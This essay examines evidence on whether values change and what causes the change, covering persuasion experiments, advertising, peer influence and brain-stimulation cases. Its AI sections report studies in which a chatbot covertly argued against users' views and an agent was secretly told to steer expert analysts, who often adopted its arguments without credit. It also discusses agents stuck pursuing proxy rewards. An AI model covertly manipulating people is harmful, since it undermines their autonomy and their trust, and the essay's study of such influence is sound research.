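In the late 1960s, Rokeach tried to change people's values by making them aware of existing conflicts among their beliefs about themselves. McLellan, who worked with him at Michigan State University, describes the procedure. Students ranked the 18 terminal values and guessed how other students had ranked them. The experimenter then showed them the actual ranking, which had freedom first and equality eleventh, and commented that students seemed much more interested in their own freedom than in other people's.

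Next, the students stated whether they sympathised with the civil rights movement and saw a second table. It showed that students who had taken part in civil rights demonstrations ranked equality 5th and freedom 6th, while unsympathetic students ranked equality 17th and freedom 2nd. The experimenter suggested that opponents of civil rights cared a great deal about their own freedom and were indifferent to everyone else's. Finally, the students compared these figures with their own rankings and marked the ones they were satisfied with. A control group only ranked the values.

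In the larger of Rokeach's two early studies, 366 students took the test again after three to five months, and 323 did so after 15 to 17 months. Both values rose in the rankings, by the following average number of places:

| | After 3 weeks | After 3–5 months | After 15–17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality, confronted students | 1.91 | 2.30 | 2.68 |
| Equality, control group | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
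| Freedom, confronted students | 1.48 | 1.16 | 1.59 |
| Freedom, control group | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

One session apparently moved equality up by about 1.2 places out of 18 after three weeks, compared with the control group, and the lead had grown to about 2.4 places after 15 to 17 months. At the two later tests, the confronted students' racial attitudes had also become more favourable to equality than the control group's. The researchers tracked some behaviour for up to 21 months and found that confronted students were more likely to do things like join the NAACP, a leading American civil rights organisation.

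Students probably did not join a civil rights organisation months later merely to please an experimenter. McLellan tested that explanation more directly with 300 students. The full procedure gave students their own rankings, other students' rankings and the experimenter's interpretation. One group received all three, and three other groups each went without a different one. Four weeks later, equality and freedom had not risen significantly in the rankings of students who had missed either the other students' rankings or the interpretation. If a hint from the experimenter were enough, the interpretation should have worked without the other students' rankings. But those rankings might also have put social pressure on the students, so the result is better evidence against simple compliance with the experimenter than against conformity.

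The figures for freedom suggest some conformity. The experimenter criticised students for putting freedom too far above equality, so it is odd that freedom rose too. A likely reason is that the first table ranked freedom 1 because it had the best average position, although that average was far from 1 (about 5 among the 116 students mentioned above). Most students would have seen that they ranked freedom lower than their peers seemed to, and some may have moved it up to match.

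Those 116 students took part in a test of whether the method worked for other topics. One version of the message compared equality with happiness instead of freedom but kept the argument about civil rights. Six weeks later, equality had risen by 2.29 places, against 0.48 in the control group. Another version kept the comparison with happiness but replaced civil rights with labour unions, and equality rose by only 0.62, not significantly different from the control group. If any conflict between a person's values and attitudes could produce the change, the second version should have worked too. The message about civil rights may have succeeded because it made students feel selfish.

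Rokeach's explanation is that the students thought of themselves as fair-minded, saw that their rankings contradicted this, became dissatisfied with themselves and changed the rankings. This leaves three possibilities for a student who moved equality from eleventh place to eighth. He may have come to care more about equality for its own sake. He may have realised that he had always cared about it more than his hasty first ranking suggested, in which case he changed a belief about his own values. Or he may have come to value equality as a means of thinking well of himself. We can't tell which from his new ranking, and he might join the NAACP in all three cases. We would learn more by asking whether he would still want other people to be treated equally if it did nothing for his opinion of himself.

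Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Grube (1984), in *The great american values test*, used the approach on television. AAPOR's *Program and Abstracts* (1984), from a conference of American opinion researchers, lists their half-hour programme as a film made for research. It aired in 1979 in the Tri-Cities area of Washington State but not in the nearby city of Yakima, which served as a comparison. In the following months, organisations whose causes matched the values in the programme asked residents for money, and people who had watched without interruption gave more than people who had not watched. Donations are a better measure than a questionnaire because they cost people money. But the viewers had chosen to watch, and people who sit through a programme about values may already have been more inclined to give. Even if the programme caused the donations, it could have done so by reminding viewers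 of causes they already cared about.

In *Inducing Change in Values, Attitudes, and Behaviors*, Grube et al. (1994) reviewed the research on self-confrontation and found support for long-term change in values, attitudes and behaviour, but concluded that the psychological mechanism needed further study. Grube had co-written the book on the broadcast, so he was not an independent judge of the method, but this makes his caution about the mechanism more credible.

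### Value-change experiments since the 1990s

Russo and colleagues searched for experiments designed to change values as Schwartz defines them. They found 25, reported in 14 articles published between 1998 and 2019. Most were meant to make people care more about others. The experiments generally showed significant changes, which were small to medium where the articles reported a size.

The most informative experiments are by Arieli, Grant and Sagiv. Israeli students spent 30 minutes reading evidence about the benefits of focusing on others, ticking off kind things they had done, recalling one such occasion and writing an essay persuading others that kindness matters. A control group did similar exercises about personality. In an experiment with 36 students, the exercises raised the importance students placed on caring for others by 0.53 standard deviations. In another, with 58 students, an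 effect of 0.43 standard deviations remained after four weeks. Students who did the exercises were also more likely to behave helpfully, so the effect extended beyond questionnaire answers. However, the samples were small, and the first experiment had only about a 69% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found.

Other experiments bear on the difference between changing a value and finding out what it is. Maio and Olson suspected that people hold many widely shared values as truisms, which they have never had to defend. They asked students to list reasons why values such as equality and helpfulness were or were not important to them. The students' ratings of these values changed, even though nobody had argued with them. Thinking about the reasons may have given the students new values, or it may only have led them to describe their existing values differently.

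The largest effects came from the smallest study, in which four people in China spent 180 days sealed in a simulated space habitat. Benevolence became more important to them and universalism less so, with effects of about two standard deviations. The experiment had no control group, and with four people even a very large average effect is uncertain. The participants also had practical reasons to get on, since they depended on one another for six months, so they may have come to value benevolence partly as a means to that.

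Seven of the 25 experiments did not measure values beforehand, and only two measured them again weeks or months later. Arieli and her colleagues did so after four weeks, and a Japanese experiment did so after three months. In the Japanese experiment, participants imagined how they would feel if they achieved each of their values, and immediately afterwards they rated their values as more important. Three months later, the increase had lasted for only three values: protecting the environment, social justice and social order. Russo and colleagues suspect that political events in Japan at the time may have reinforced the last two.

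Most participants were undergraduates, and the reviewers warn that researchers may have left failed experiments unpublished. The reviewers conclude that experiments can change how important people consider their values, but that it is still unclear how long these changes last. Even a lasting change would not necessarily be a change in a terminal value, because Schwartz's questionnaires, like Rokeach's rankings, measure how important something is to people, not whether they want it for its own sake. The results of experiments on political persuasion, which mostly record attitudes to policies, could even more easily reflect changes of belief.

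### Mistaking means for ends

A computer system that learns what people want from their choices faces the same difficulty. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she prefers the taste, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes the taste and eats them for her health.

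Marklund and colleagues show that even slight confusion of this kind can lead to the worst possible result. Their model has three states: a common state, an instrumental goal and a terminal goal. The person's true reward per step is 0 in the common state, −1 in the instrumental goal and M, a large number, in the terminal goal. An agent that tries to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability, ε, at each step. From the instrumental goal it can stay or move to the terminal goal, and from the terminal goal it returns to the common state.

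Take M = 20 and ε = 1/100. A full loop lasts 102 steps on average, about 100 of them spent waiting in the common state. It earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best the agent can do for the person. Now suppose the system has learned every reward correctly except that of the instrumental goal, which it sets at 1 instead of −1 because it has detected that people like to get there. By this mistaken measure, a full loop earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. So the agent goes there and never leaves. The person then receives −1 at every step, the lowest average the model allows.

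More generally, let r be the person's true reward for being in a state, and let V be the state's value once we count the future rewards it is likely to lead to. Leaving aside changes of scale, the learned reward r̂ confuses the two to a degree β if

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

where β is greater than 0 and at most 1. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small β is, an agent that maximises r̂ will get stuck at the instrumental goal if M is large enough and ε small enough.

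They also show how a common method of learning rewards produces this confusion. People choose between short sequences of behaviour, and the method assumes that they pick the one with the higher total reward. But people also consider where each sequence ends and what is likely to follow. The method doesn't model these expectations separately, so it counts them as reward. In an idealised case, with unlimited data and comparisons between single steps, it learns V instead of r, which is complete confusion (β = 1).

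Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent has to get past a ladder to reach a key and complete the level. One agent, trained on a learned reward function, climbed to the top rung and stayed there because the function rewarded it for being close to success. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists first ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, then build up to longer periods. If the AI has learned to treat a short abstention as a goal in itself, it may keep producing short abstentions and never cure anyone, because a cured patient has no more compulsions to resist.

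The proof covers only the three-state model. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in richer settings where the states people most want are hard to revisit often, and the states that merely lead to them are easy to revisit but bring little reward themselves. How often real systems meet these conditions is an open question.

The same confusion would make a system detect changes of value where there are none. Suppose Alice has always disliked vegetables and eats them only for her health, but the assistant has recorded that she enjoys them. If she reads that they are less healthy than she thought and switches to ice cream, the assistant will wrongly infer that her tastes have changed. It could have found out earlier why she eats vegetables by offering her ice cream that she believed to be just as healthy. This offer would have served the same purpose as the guaranteed success in the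 charity example.

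## Finding out whether advertising, social pressure or AI caused the change

Finley became obsessed with jazz after a recommender system started showing Finley videos about it. The recommender caused the change only if Finley would not love jazz today had the videos never appeared, and nobody can rerun those weeks without the videos to check.

### Why the order of events is not enough

Let V₁ be how much Finley values jazz after the videos, and V₀ how much Finley would have valued it by the same date without them. The effect of the videos is V₁ − V₀, but we can only ever observe V₁. People tend to use Finley's earlier attitude, V(before), as a stand-in for V₀. The change they then see has two parts:

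V₁ − V(before) = (V₁ − V₀) + (V₀ − V(before))

The last bracket is the change that would have happened anyway. Perhaps Finley had just moved to a city full of jazz clubs and would soon have visited one. This bracket also includes apparent changes caused by quirks of measurement. In Rokeach's experiment, equality also rose in the control group's rankings. Without that group, he would have overstated his method's effect after three weeks by more than half.

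Comparing Finley with users who never saw the videos doesn't help much. A recommender serves jazz to people whose behaviour suggests they will like it, so those users probably differed from Finley from the start. The usual solution is to let chance decide who gets the videos. Suppose a platform serves them to 1,000 users picked at random and withholds them from another 1,000. A month later, 80 people in the first group love jazz, and 50 in the second. The groups differed only by luck beforehand, so the videos probably added about 30 jazz lovers.

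We also have to say what "without the videos" means. The platform might have served chess videos instead, or a friend might have taken Finley to a concert. Removing one influence from someone's life is also different from removing every influence of that kind, and some famous disagreements about advertising come partly from confusing the two.

### Whether producers create the wants they satisfy

Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, argued that in rich societies producers create the wants that their goods satisfy. This happens passively when one family's new car makes the neighbours want one, and actively through advertising and salesmanship. He reasoned that if production creates a want, the want can't justify the production.

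His evidence was mostly about spending. American firms spent about 110 billion dollars on advertising in 1987, according to a later edition, and spending on advertising broadly rises with spending on production. He also argued that wants that need an advertising campaign can't be very urgent, since nobody needs to tell a hungry man that he wants food. But firms advertise most when they expect to sell most, so advertising and sales would rise together even if the advertisements persuaded nobody.

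The economist Friedrich Hayek accepted that most wants come from outside but denied that this made them less important. In a 1961 essay, reprinted in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025), he guessed that our only innate wants are food, shelter and sex, and that we learn to want everything else by seeing other people enjoy it. His own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope came from other people, and nobody wanted literature before it existed. Schools deliberately give children a taste for poetry, and few people think the taste is worthless for that reason.

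Galbraith had partly anticipated this reply. He allowed that a want might have a bizarre or even immoral origin and still deserve to be satisfied, and objected only when the process of satisfying wants also creates them. But literature also creates the wants it satisfies, so Hayek's example does count against him. Galbraith can still worry that a richer society may be no better off, because its wants grow as fast as its output. That may be true of a man who buys a car to match his neighbour's, but it is less plausible of a woman who discovers Trollope at forty and has forty-seven novels to look forward to. We can't tell which of them gained by looking at where their wants came from.

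Hayek's second objection was that although every producer tries to shape what people want, none can "determine" what a particular consumer will want, because each competes with all the others and with the example of friends and neighbours. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if producers could do this. But Hayek was asking what someone would want without one firm's efforts, while Galbraith was asking what people would want without the whole system of selling. Advertising as a whole might greatly change what people want even if one firm's advertisements made almost no difference.

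Philosophers later argued about whether advertisements would violate a consumer's autonomy, or self-government, if they did create desires. Arrington, in *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982), examined techniques such as exaggerated praise and subliminal messages, and concluded that advertising neither inherently nor frequently violates autonomy. College of Charleston lecture notes on the article illustrate his view with a woman who wants a face cream. Even if an advertisement gave her the desire, the desire is her own as long as she is aware of it, really wants the cream and does not reject the desire. Similarly, a thief's desire to steal is autonomous if he is glad to be a thief, but not if he wishes he didn't want to steal.

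Crisp, in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* (1987), replied that persuasive advertising manipulates people without their knowledge and for no good reason. It produces desires in a way that removes the possibility of deciding, which he thought autonomy requires. Arrington's test concerns the woman's present attitude to her desire, and Crisp's concerns how she acquired it. Both could be right about her if she endorses an installed desire. But neither test establishes whether the advertisement caused the desire.

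### What advertising experiments have found

People who clicked on search advertisements for the online marketplace eBay bought a lot, but most of them had already wanted to shop there. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports that when eBay stopped paying for advertisements on searches for its own name, nearly all the visitors those advertisements had brought came through the free search results instead. The company then switched off its other search advertisements in some American regions and left them on elsewhere. Without the advertisements, new and occasional customers bought less, but frequent customers, who accounted for most of the advertising cost, bought as much as before.

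Television advertising seems to have small effects too. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, compared sales of 288 consumer brands in places and weeks with different amounts of advertising. For a typical brand, doubling the advertising would raise sales by only about 1%. More than 80% of the brands would have made more money by advertising slightly less.

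These results fit Hayek's view that no producer determines what people want. They are much weaker evidence against Galbraith, because each comparison changes one company's advertising and leaves all other advertising in place. The comparisons also measure purchases, which can change without a change in terminal values. A woman who switches detergent after seeing an advertisement still wants clean clothes, and may now believe that another brand cleans them better. Even if she buys more of everything, we would have to find out whether she values having things for its own sake or wants them for something else they bring her.

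Psychologists come closer to creating a desire when they pair products with things people already like. In a 1982 experiment, Gerald Gorn showed students a picture of a coloured pen while playing music they either liked or disliked. When they later chose a pen to keep, 79% of those who had heard the pleasant music took the advertised colour, against 30% of those who had heard the unpleasant music. Kellaris and Cox repeated the experiment several times in 1989 and could not reproduce the result. The broader effect is better established. *Evaluative Conditioning in Humans* (Hofmann and colleagues, 2010) combined more than 200 studies and found that pairing something with pleasant or unpleasant material shifted people's liking for it by about half a standard deviation, and by more among people who had noticed the pairing.

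On Mele's definition, someone who values a pen for its own sake must think it good, not just find it attractive. Such experiments also usually measure liking in the same session as the pairings. They make it plausible that an advertisement could make people like something without giving them a reason, but they don't show that a terminal value can begin this way, or how many pairings it would take.

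### Saying what the group says

Social pressure can also change what people say without changing their minds. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, a student judged which of three lines matched a fourth, after several people working for Asch had given the same wrong answer aloud. Students gave the group's wrong answer about a third of the time, although people judging alone almost never made a mistake. When Asch let students write their answers privately, they followed the group much less often. Much of the conformity was therefore only public, and someone who heard only the spoken answers would have wrongly concluded that those students had changed their minds.

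*Conformity to the Opinions of Other People Lasts for No More Than 3 Days* (Huang, Kendrick and Yu, 2014) used a delay to test whether conformity reflects a change in private opinion. Participants rated the attractiveness of faces, learned how a group of their peers had rated each one, and rated the same faces again after one day, three days, seven days or three months. Their new ratings leaned towards the group's after one and three days, but not after seven. Participants who were only being polite would have had little reason to keep it up for three days, so the peers' ratings probably did change what they thought, but only briefly. The experiment did not test whether the change would last if people heard the group's opinions every day, as they do in ordinary life. It also measured taste in faces, not terminal values.

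Researchers studying values themselves mostly have to follow people who move between groups, and people choose their groups. *Value Stability and Change During Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (Bardi et al., 2014) tracked new police recruits in training, psychology and business students, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In all three cases, people's values already suited their new surroundings soon after they arrived. Someone surveying serving police officers could therefore easily conclude that the job had instilled values that had in fact led them to apply. The migrants, whose lives had changed in the most ways, showed a more noticeable shift in values towards their new setting.

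In *Personal Values Before and After Migration*, Lönnqvist, Jasinskaja-Lahti and Verkasalo (2011) questioned people of Finnish descent in Russia who were about to settle in Finland, and questioned them again after they arrived. Universalism and security had become more important to them, and power and achievement less. Two years after the move, their values had shifted back towards where they started. The initial change therefore looks more like a reaction to the upheaval of moving than a lasting effect of living in Finnish society.

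Universities sometimes provide a better comparison by assigning roommates without regard to their opinions. Strother and colleagues (2021) studied such assignments in *College Roommates Have a Modest but Significant Influence on Each Other's Political Ideology*. Students' political views moved somewhat closer to those of their roommates, and conservatives moved the most. Since the students had not picked one another, like-minded people choosing to live together can't explain the resemblance. This is good evidence that peers cause change over months. However, the study measured political ideology, which mixes terminal values with beliefs about what governments can achieve.

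### Conversations with AI

AI systems make it much easier to run experiments on persuasion, because researchers can assign thousands of people to the same persuader. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a position on British policy, chatted by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. They did not know whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, which gives an estimate of how people would have rated the position after a conversation without persuasion.

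Compared with that group, AI moved attitudes by about 13 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points after eight hours of paid preparation on issues they had chosen, and professional canvassers moved them by 6.9. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed but did not close its lead over them.

The AI's advantage probably came from the number of factual claims it made. It wrote almost instantly and at length, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to a human's speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups of persuaders, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion, whether or not the claims were accurate. People who change their view of a policy after hearing three dozen claims about it have most likely changed their beliefs about what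 the policy does, and may still want exactly what they wanted before.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more. Giving away money suggests more than politeness. But the AI had instructions to explain what donations achieve, so, as with the woman who cancelled her monthly donation, people may have changed their beliefs about what their money could do rather than their values.

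The effects also faded. The researchers contacted people again in September 2026:

| | Effect right after the conversation | Effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI on policy attitudes | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| Human persuaders on policy attitudes | 7.3 points | Not detectable after 5–10 months |
| AI on donations | 21.3 pence | Not detectable after about 4.5 months |

The remaining 1.9 points are hard to explain as a wish to please the researchers, but about six sevenths of the original effect had gone. Shorter follow-ups also found that only part of the effect lasted. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after one month. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes election experiments in which about half remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United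 States. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but attempts to make them more confident failed. If AI weakens convictions more easily than it strengthens them, a single conversation is unlikely to install a new terminal value.

Attitudes also don't always predict behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on what people did. But Hackenburg and colleagues note from earlier research that AI's effects on attitudes and on actions can be uncorrelated, and that information-heavy conversations are less effective at prompting political action. We may therefore learn little about what someone would now make sacrifices for from a list of the policies they have come to favour.

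### Influence outside the laboratory

All of these experiments put people in front of a persuader, but in ordinary life a message has to reach someone before it can persuade them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) studied acceptance among 19,145 people and found that AI models persuaded better than standard campaign advertisements. But a campaign can show an advertisement to people who would never agree to debate a chatbot.

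In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions for eight weeks: a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point (0.034 standard deviations), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points (0.36 standard deviations).

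The covert chatbot's effect may have been small because it could argue only when a user raised the subject, and most people presumably have little reason to discuss one economic policy with a chatbot. The result therefore doesn't establish that covert argument is twenty times weaker than open argument. The effect could be larger for a subject that a person brings up every evening, such as loneliness, money or a troubled marriage. The experiment does show that this kind of hidden persuasion changed opinions about a policy very little over eight weeks of ordinary use, and nobody has shown that values are easier to change.

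Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that the superhuman persuasion found in studies has not carried over to the world outside them. The result from Velez and colleagues supports this claim for covert argument. But a lack of visible cases is weaker evidence than an experiment, because if chatbots were slowly moving everyone in the same direction, there would be no unaffected group to compare them with.

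Recommendation feeds are easier to test under ordinary conditions, because a platform can change what a user sees without a conversation. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta showed consenting Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order instead of their usual feeds. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that over three months these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw quite different content. Their political attitudes, including their dislike of the other party, did not measurably change.

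Two later experiments on X did find changes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds for ten days. Feelings towards the other party shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer with fewer hostile posts and colder with more. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, randomly assigned users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm moved towards more conservative positions on several issues, but people who switched away from it did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch.

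That asymmetry might explain why the Meta study found so little. Its participants had already used the algorithmic feeds for years. V₀ for them is what they would think if they had never had the algorithm, and their views after three months without it may be a poor substitute.

The feed experiments measured attitudes to parties and issues. As in the advertising experiments, only some people's exposure changed, so participants still lived among friends, journalists and politicians who used the ordinary feeds. If feeds change values mainly by changing whole communities, these experiments would miss most of the effect. No one has randomly assigned children to grow up with or without recommendation feeds and then asked them as adults what they value.

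### Working back from a group to one person

Even a perfect experiment gives an average, while Finley wants to know about Finley. The average does put a limit on the answer. Let p₁ be the share of people who hold a value after an influence, and p₀ the share who hold it in a comparison group without the influence. Among those who hold the value after the influence, the share who hold it because of the influence is at least

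(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

In the jazz example, that is (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.08, or 37.5%. If Finley was a typical member of the first group, there is at least a 37.5% chance that the videos made the difference. The true figure may be higher, because the videos could also have put some people off jazz. If they put off 20 of the 50 people who would otherwise have come to love it, then only 30 of the 80 jazz lovers would have loved it without the videos. The other 50, or 62.5%, would love it because of them.

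By the same arithmetic, we can learn little about an individual from a small average effect. Suppose half of all users would have opposed a policy anyway, and a covert chatbot raises that to 51%. For a user who now opposes it, the chance that the chatbot was responsible is at least 1 in 51. If an open conversation raises the figure to 71% instead, the chance that the conversation was responsible is at least 21 in 71, or about 30%. Further facts about the person can change the estimate. If Finley had no friends who liked jazz and lived far from any club, Finley should be compared with other people in that position, fewer of whom would have found jazz without help.

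An experiment with professional analysts shows that this lower limit can be high. As Mediafax reports in *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin had 50 analysts evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms with the help of an AI agent. The analysts had to make four choices of method, each between two reasonable options, and the researchers secretly told the agent to favour one option at random. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Among those who had already stated a preference, 60% switched if the agent argued for the other option, and 6% switched if it agreed with them. By the formula, at least nine in ten of the analysts who switched after a disagreement would have kept their choice if the agent had agreed with them. We can't say how many would have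 switched without an agent, because the agent's agreement may have made the analysts it agreed with more confident.

Afterwards, 52% of those who answered a questionnaire said that their final recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's. They may have been right, because the agent influenced the recommendation much less than the methods. When the agent favoured extending the programme to every farm, 54% recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. But 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments to explain their work, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% said where they came from. These were technical choices, which people may hand over more readily than their values. Still, an analyst asked why she chose a method could give a good reason without mentioning the agent that supplied it.

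## Removing the suspected cause to see whether the value remains

A person who suspects an influence can also remove it and wait. Finley can delete the app that kept serving jazz videos and check six months later whether the love of jazz is still there. If it is gone, Finley can reinstall the app and see whether that love comes back.

### What each result supports

An influence can start a value, keep it going, or do both. The honest woman's parents taught her to value honesty, but she may still value it thirty years after their deaths. When we remove an influence, we learn only whether it was keeping the value going.

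| After the influence stops | Likely explanation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The value fades, and returns when the influence does | The influence was keeping the value going | Something else came and went at the same times, or the person never held the value and only went along |
| The value fades and does not return | The influence may have been keeping it going | The person was losing interest anyway |
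| The value remains | The influence is not what keeps it going now | The influence started the value, or had nothing to do with it |

Restoring the influence makes the test much stronger, because people also gain and lose interests for unrelated reasons. Suppose that in any month there is a 1 in 10 chance that Finley would lose a passion for jazz, or regain it, regardless of the app. Losing it in the month after deleting the app is then weak evidence. But suppose the passion disappears when Finley deletes the app, returns when Finley reinstalls it, and disappears when Finley deletes it again, within a month each time. The chance of all three being coincidences is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000.

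The test also works only if the influence is completely gone. People who switched off X's algorithm kept following the activists it had led them to, so part of its effect stayed in their feeds. Physical causes are easier to test this way, because doctors can usually say when a drug, a tumour or an electric current was present.

### Gambling and other urges under dopamine drugs

Doctors often treat Parkinson's disease with dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate the brain's dopamine receptors. Some patients who take them start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. *Redefining Non-Motor Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease* puts the share of Parkinson's patients with such disorders at 6% to 45%. In a European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, about 45% of patients reported at least one such behaviour. Binge eating was the most common, at 23.2%, and 4.2%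 reported pathological gambling. Patients on agonists reported each behaviour more often than patients who had never taken them.

Nobody assigned those patients to their drugs at random. Men, people who fall ill young and people who had addictive traits before the illness are more susceptible, and doctors may prescribe agonists to some of these groups more often. But doctors also give agonists to people without Parkinson's, to treat prolactinoma, a benign tumour of the pituitary gland. *Treatment of Prolactinoma* reports that 8% of treated patients met the criteria for hypersexuality on a questionnaire, compared with none of the controls. Parkinson's disease can't explain that difference. Recovering sex hormone levels might explain some of it, because the tumour suppresses these hormones and patients with normal levels are at greater risk.

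When patients stop the drug, the urges usually weaken, but they may not disappear. Lu, Xun and Wang, in *Pathological gambling in a patient on piribedil*, cite a follow-up study in which patients who reduced or stopped their agonists had varying degrees of relief. In the European survey, most of the behaviours were less common among people who had stopped the drugs than among people still taking them. Some people presumably stopped because they were gambling or overspending, so we would expect this group to have had more problems at the start, which makes its lower rates stronger evidence that stopping helps.

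Stopping the drug also changes other things. When Lu and colleagues' patient came off piribedil, his tremor and unsteady walking returned, and his doctors prescribed two other drugs to control them. A man who stops gambling in the weeks after coming off an agonist also has worse symptoms, a new prescription and a family who now know about the gambling.

### Telling a craving from a value

Even if the drug clearly causes the gambling, it may not have changed what the gambler values. On Mele's definition, he values gambling only if he is drawn to it and also thinks it good. *Nonmotor Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease in 2012* describes patients who try and fail to control what they do, and compulsive shoppers who find the impulse to buy irresistible, intrusive or senseless. Someone who finds his own urge senseless hardly thinks that its object is good. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's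 Disease* includes pleasure among the core features of these disorders, but a person can enjoy something while thinking it worthless or harmful. If his gambling stops when the drug does, he has most likely lost a craving while his values stayed the same.

Hobbies are less clear. In the European survey, 14.7% of patients reported "hobbyism", an excessive preoccupation with a hobby. A retired engineer, for example, might start painting for six hours a day after his doctor raises his dose. He may feel driven to paint and also think painting is one of the best things he has ever done. His doctor could ask whether he would be sorry to lose the interest along with the urge, and whether he wishes he had started at thirty. If he answers yes to both, the drug may have given him a new value as well as a compulsion. Lowering the dose would then show whether he still paints, even if only for an hour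 on Sundays.

### A tumour that grew back

*From Neuroscience to Law* describes a case that comes close to a full test, because the cause disappeared, returned and disappeared again. A 40-year-old man with no known history of sexual interest in children began to collect pornography, some of it involving children, and made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter, for which a court convicted him. He later went to hospital with a headache, and a scan showed a tumour displacing his right orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps control impulses. After surgeons removed the tumour, he completed a Sexaholics Anonymous programme and went home. A year later the headache came back and he was secretly collecting pornography again. The tumour had regrown, and after it was removed a second time, his symptoms abated again.

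His relapse makes it less likely that the programme or the shock of the conviction caused his earlier improvement, since he had already been through both when the tumour grew back. If he had returned home and never relapsed, we could have credited either one.

But the tumour probably did not make him value what he did. In hospital he told staff he was afraid he would rape his landlady, and people don't usually dread doing what they think is good. He also propositioned the nurses and seemed unconcerned when he urinated on himself, which suggests a general loss of control. *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia*, a systematic review of such cases, concludes that they involve disinhibition or a heightened sex drive rather than a true change of sexual interest. Earlier researchers had thought that damage to the amygdala could produce a true change.

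### The man who became a Johnny Cash fan

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a better candidate for a new value. The patient, Mr. B., had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In 2006 surgeons implanted electrodes to deliver a continuous current to his nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward. Within six months his score on the standard symptom scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt calm and confident, and took the nickname "Mr. B. II" because he thought the treatment had made him a better man.

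Music had not mattered much to him before the operation, and for decades he had liked the same bands, the Rolling Stones above all. About half a year after it, he happened to hear "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Johnny Cash's CDs and DVDs and for years listened to almost nothing else, without ever tiring of it. But whenever his stimulators ran down or were accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash and played his old favourites again.

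This was an accidental withdrawal test, and it seems to have happened more than once. Mr. B. evidently did not plan his return to the Stones, so he was probably not acting out what he thought the device should do. Mantione and colleagues also argue that he had not just acquired a new compulsion. He felt no anxiety before listening and no discomfort if someone prevented him. He also preferred Cash's recordings from the seventies and eighties because Cash's voice was fuller when he was older. That preference suggests that he thought the music was good and was not only satisfying a compulsion.

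We know less about how the current produced the taste. It may have changed how his brain responds to rhythm and pitch. Or it may have made him confident, and Cash's music suited that confidence. When he listened, he paced the room and felt like the hero of a film. If confidence was the link, another equally effective treatment might also have made him a fan. Either way, the taste seems to have depended on the current from day to day, even though he had years to get used to it.

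"Mr. B. II" plainly preferred himself with the stimulators on. Relief from a crippling illness would be reason enough for that, whatever he thought of Johnny Cash. He also gave this opinion while the current was running, which raises the question of whether Mr. B. with the stimulators on or Mr. B. with them off should decide on his treatment. He is only one patient, and a taste in music is a small part of what anyone cares about.

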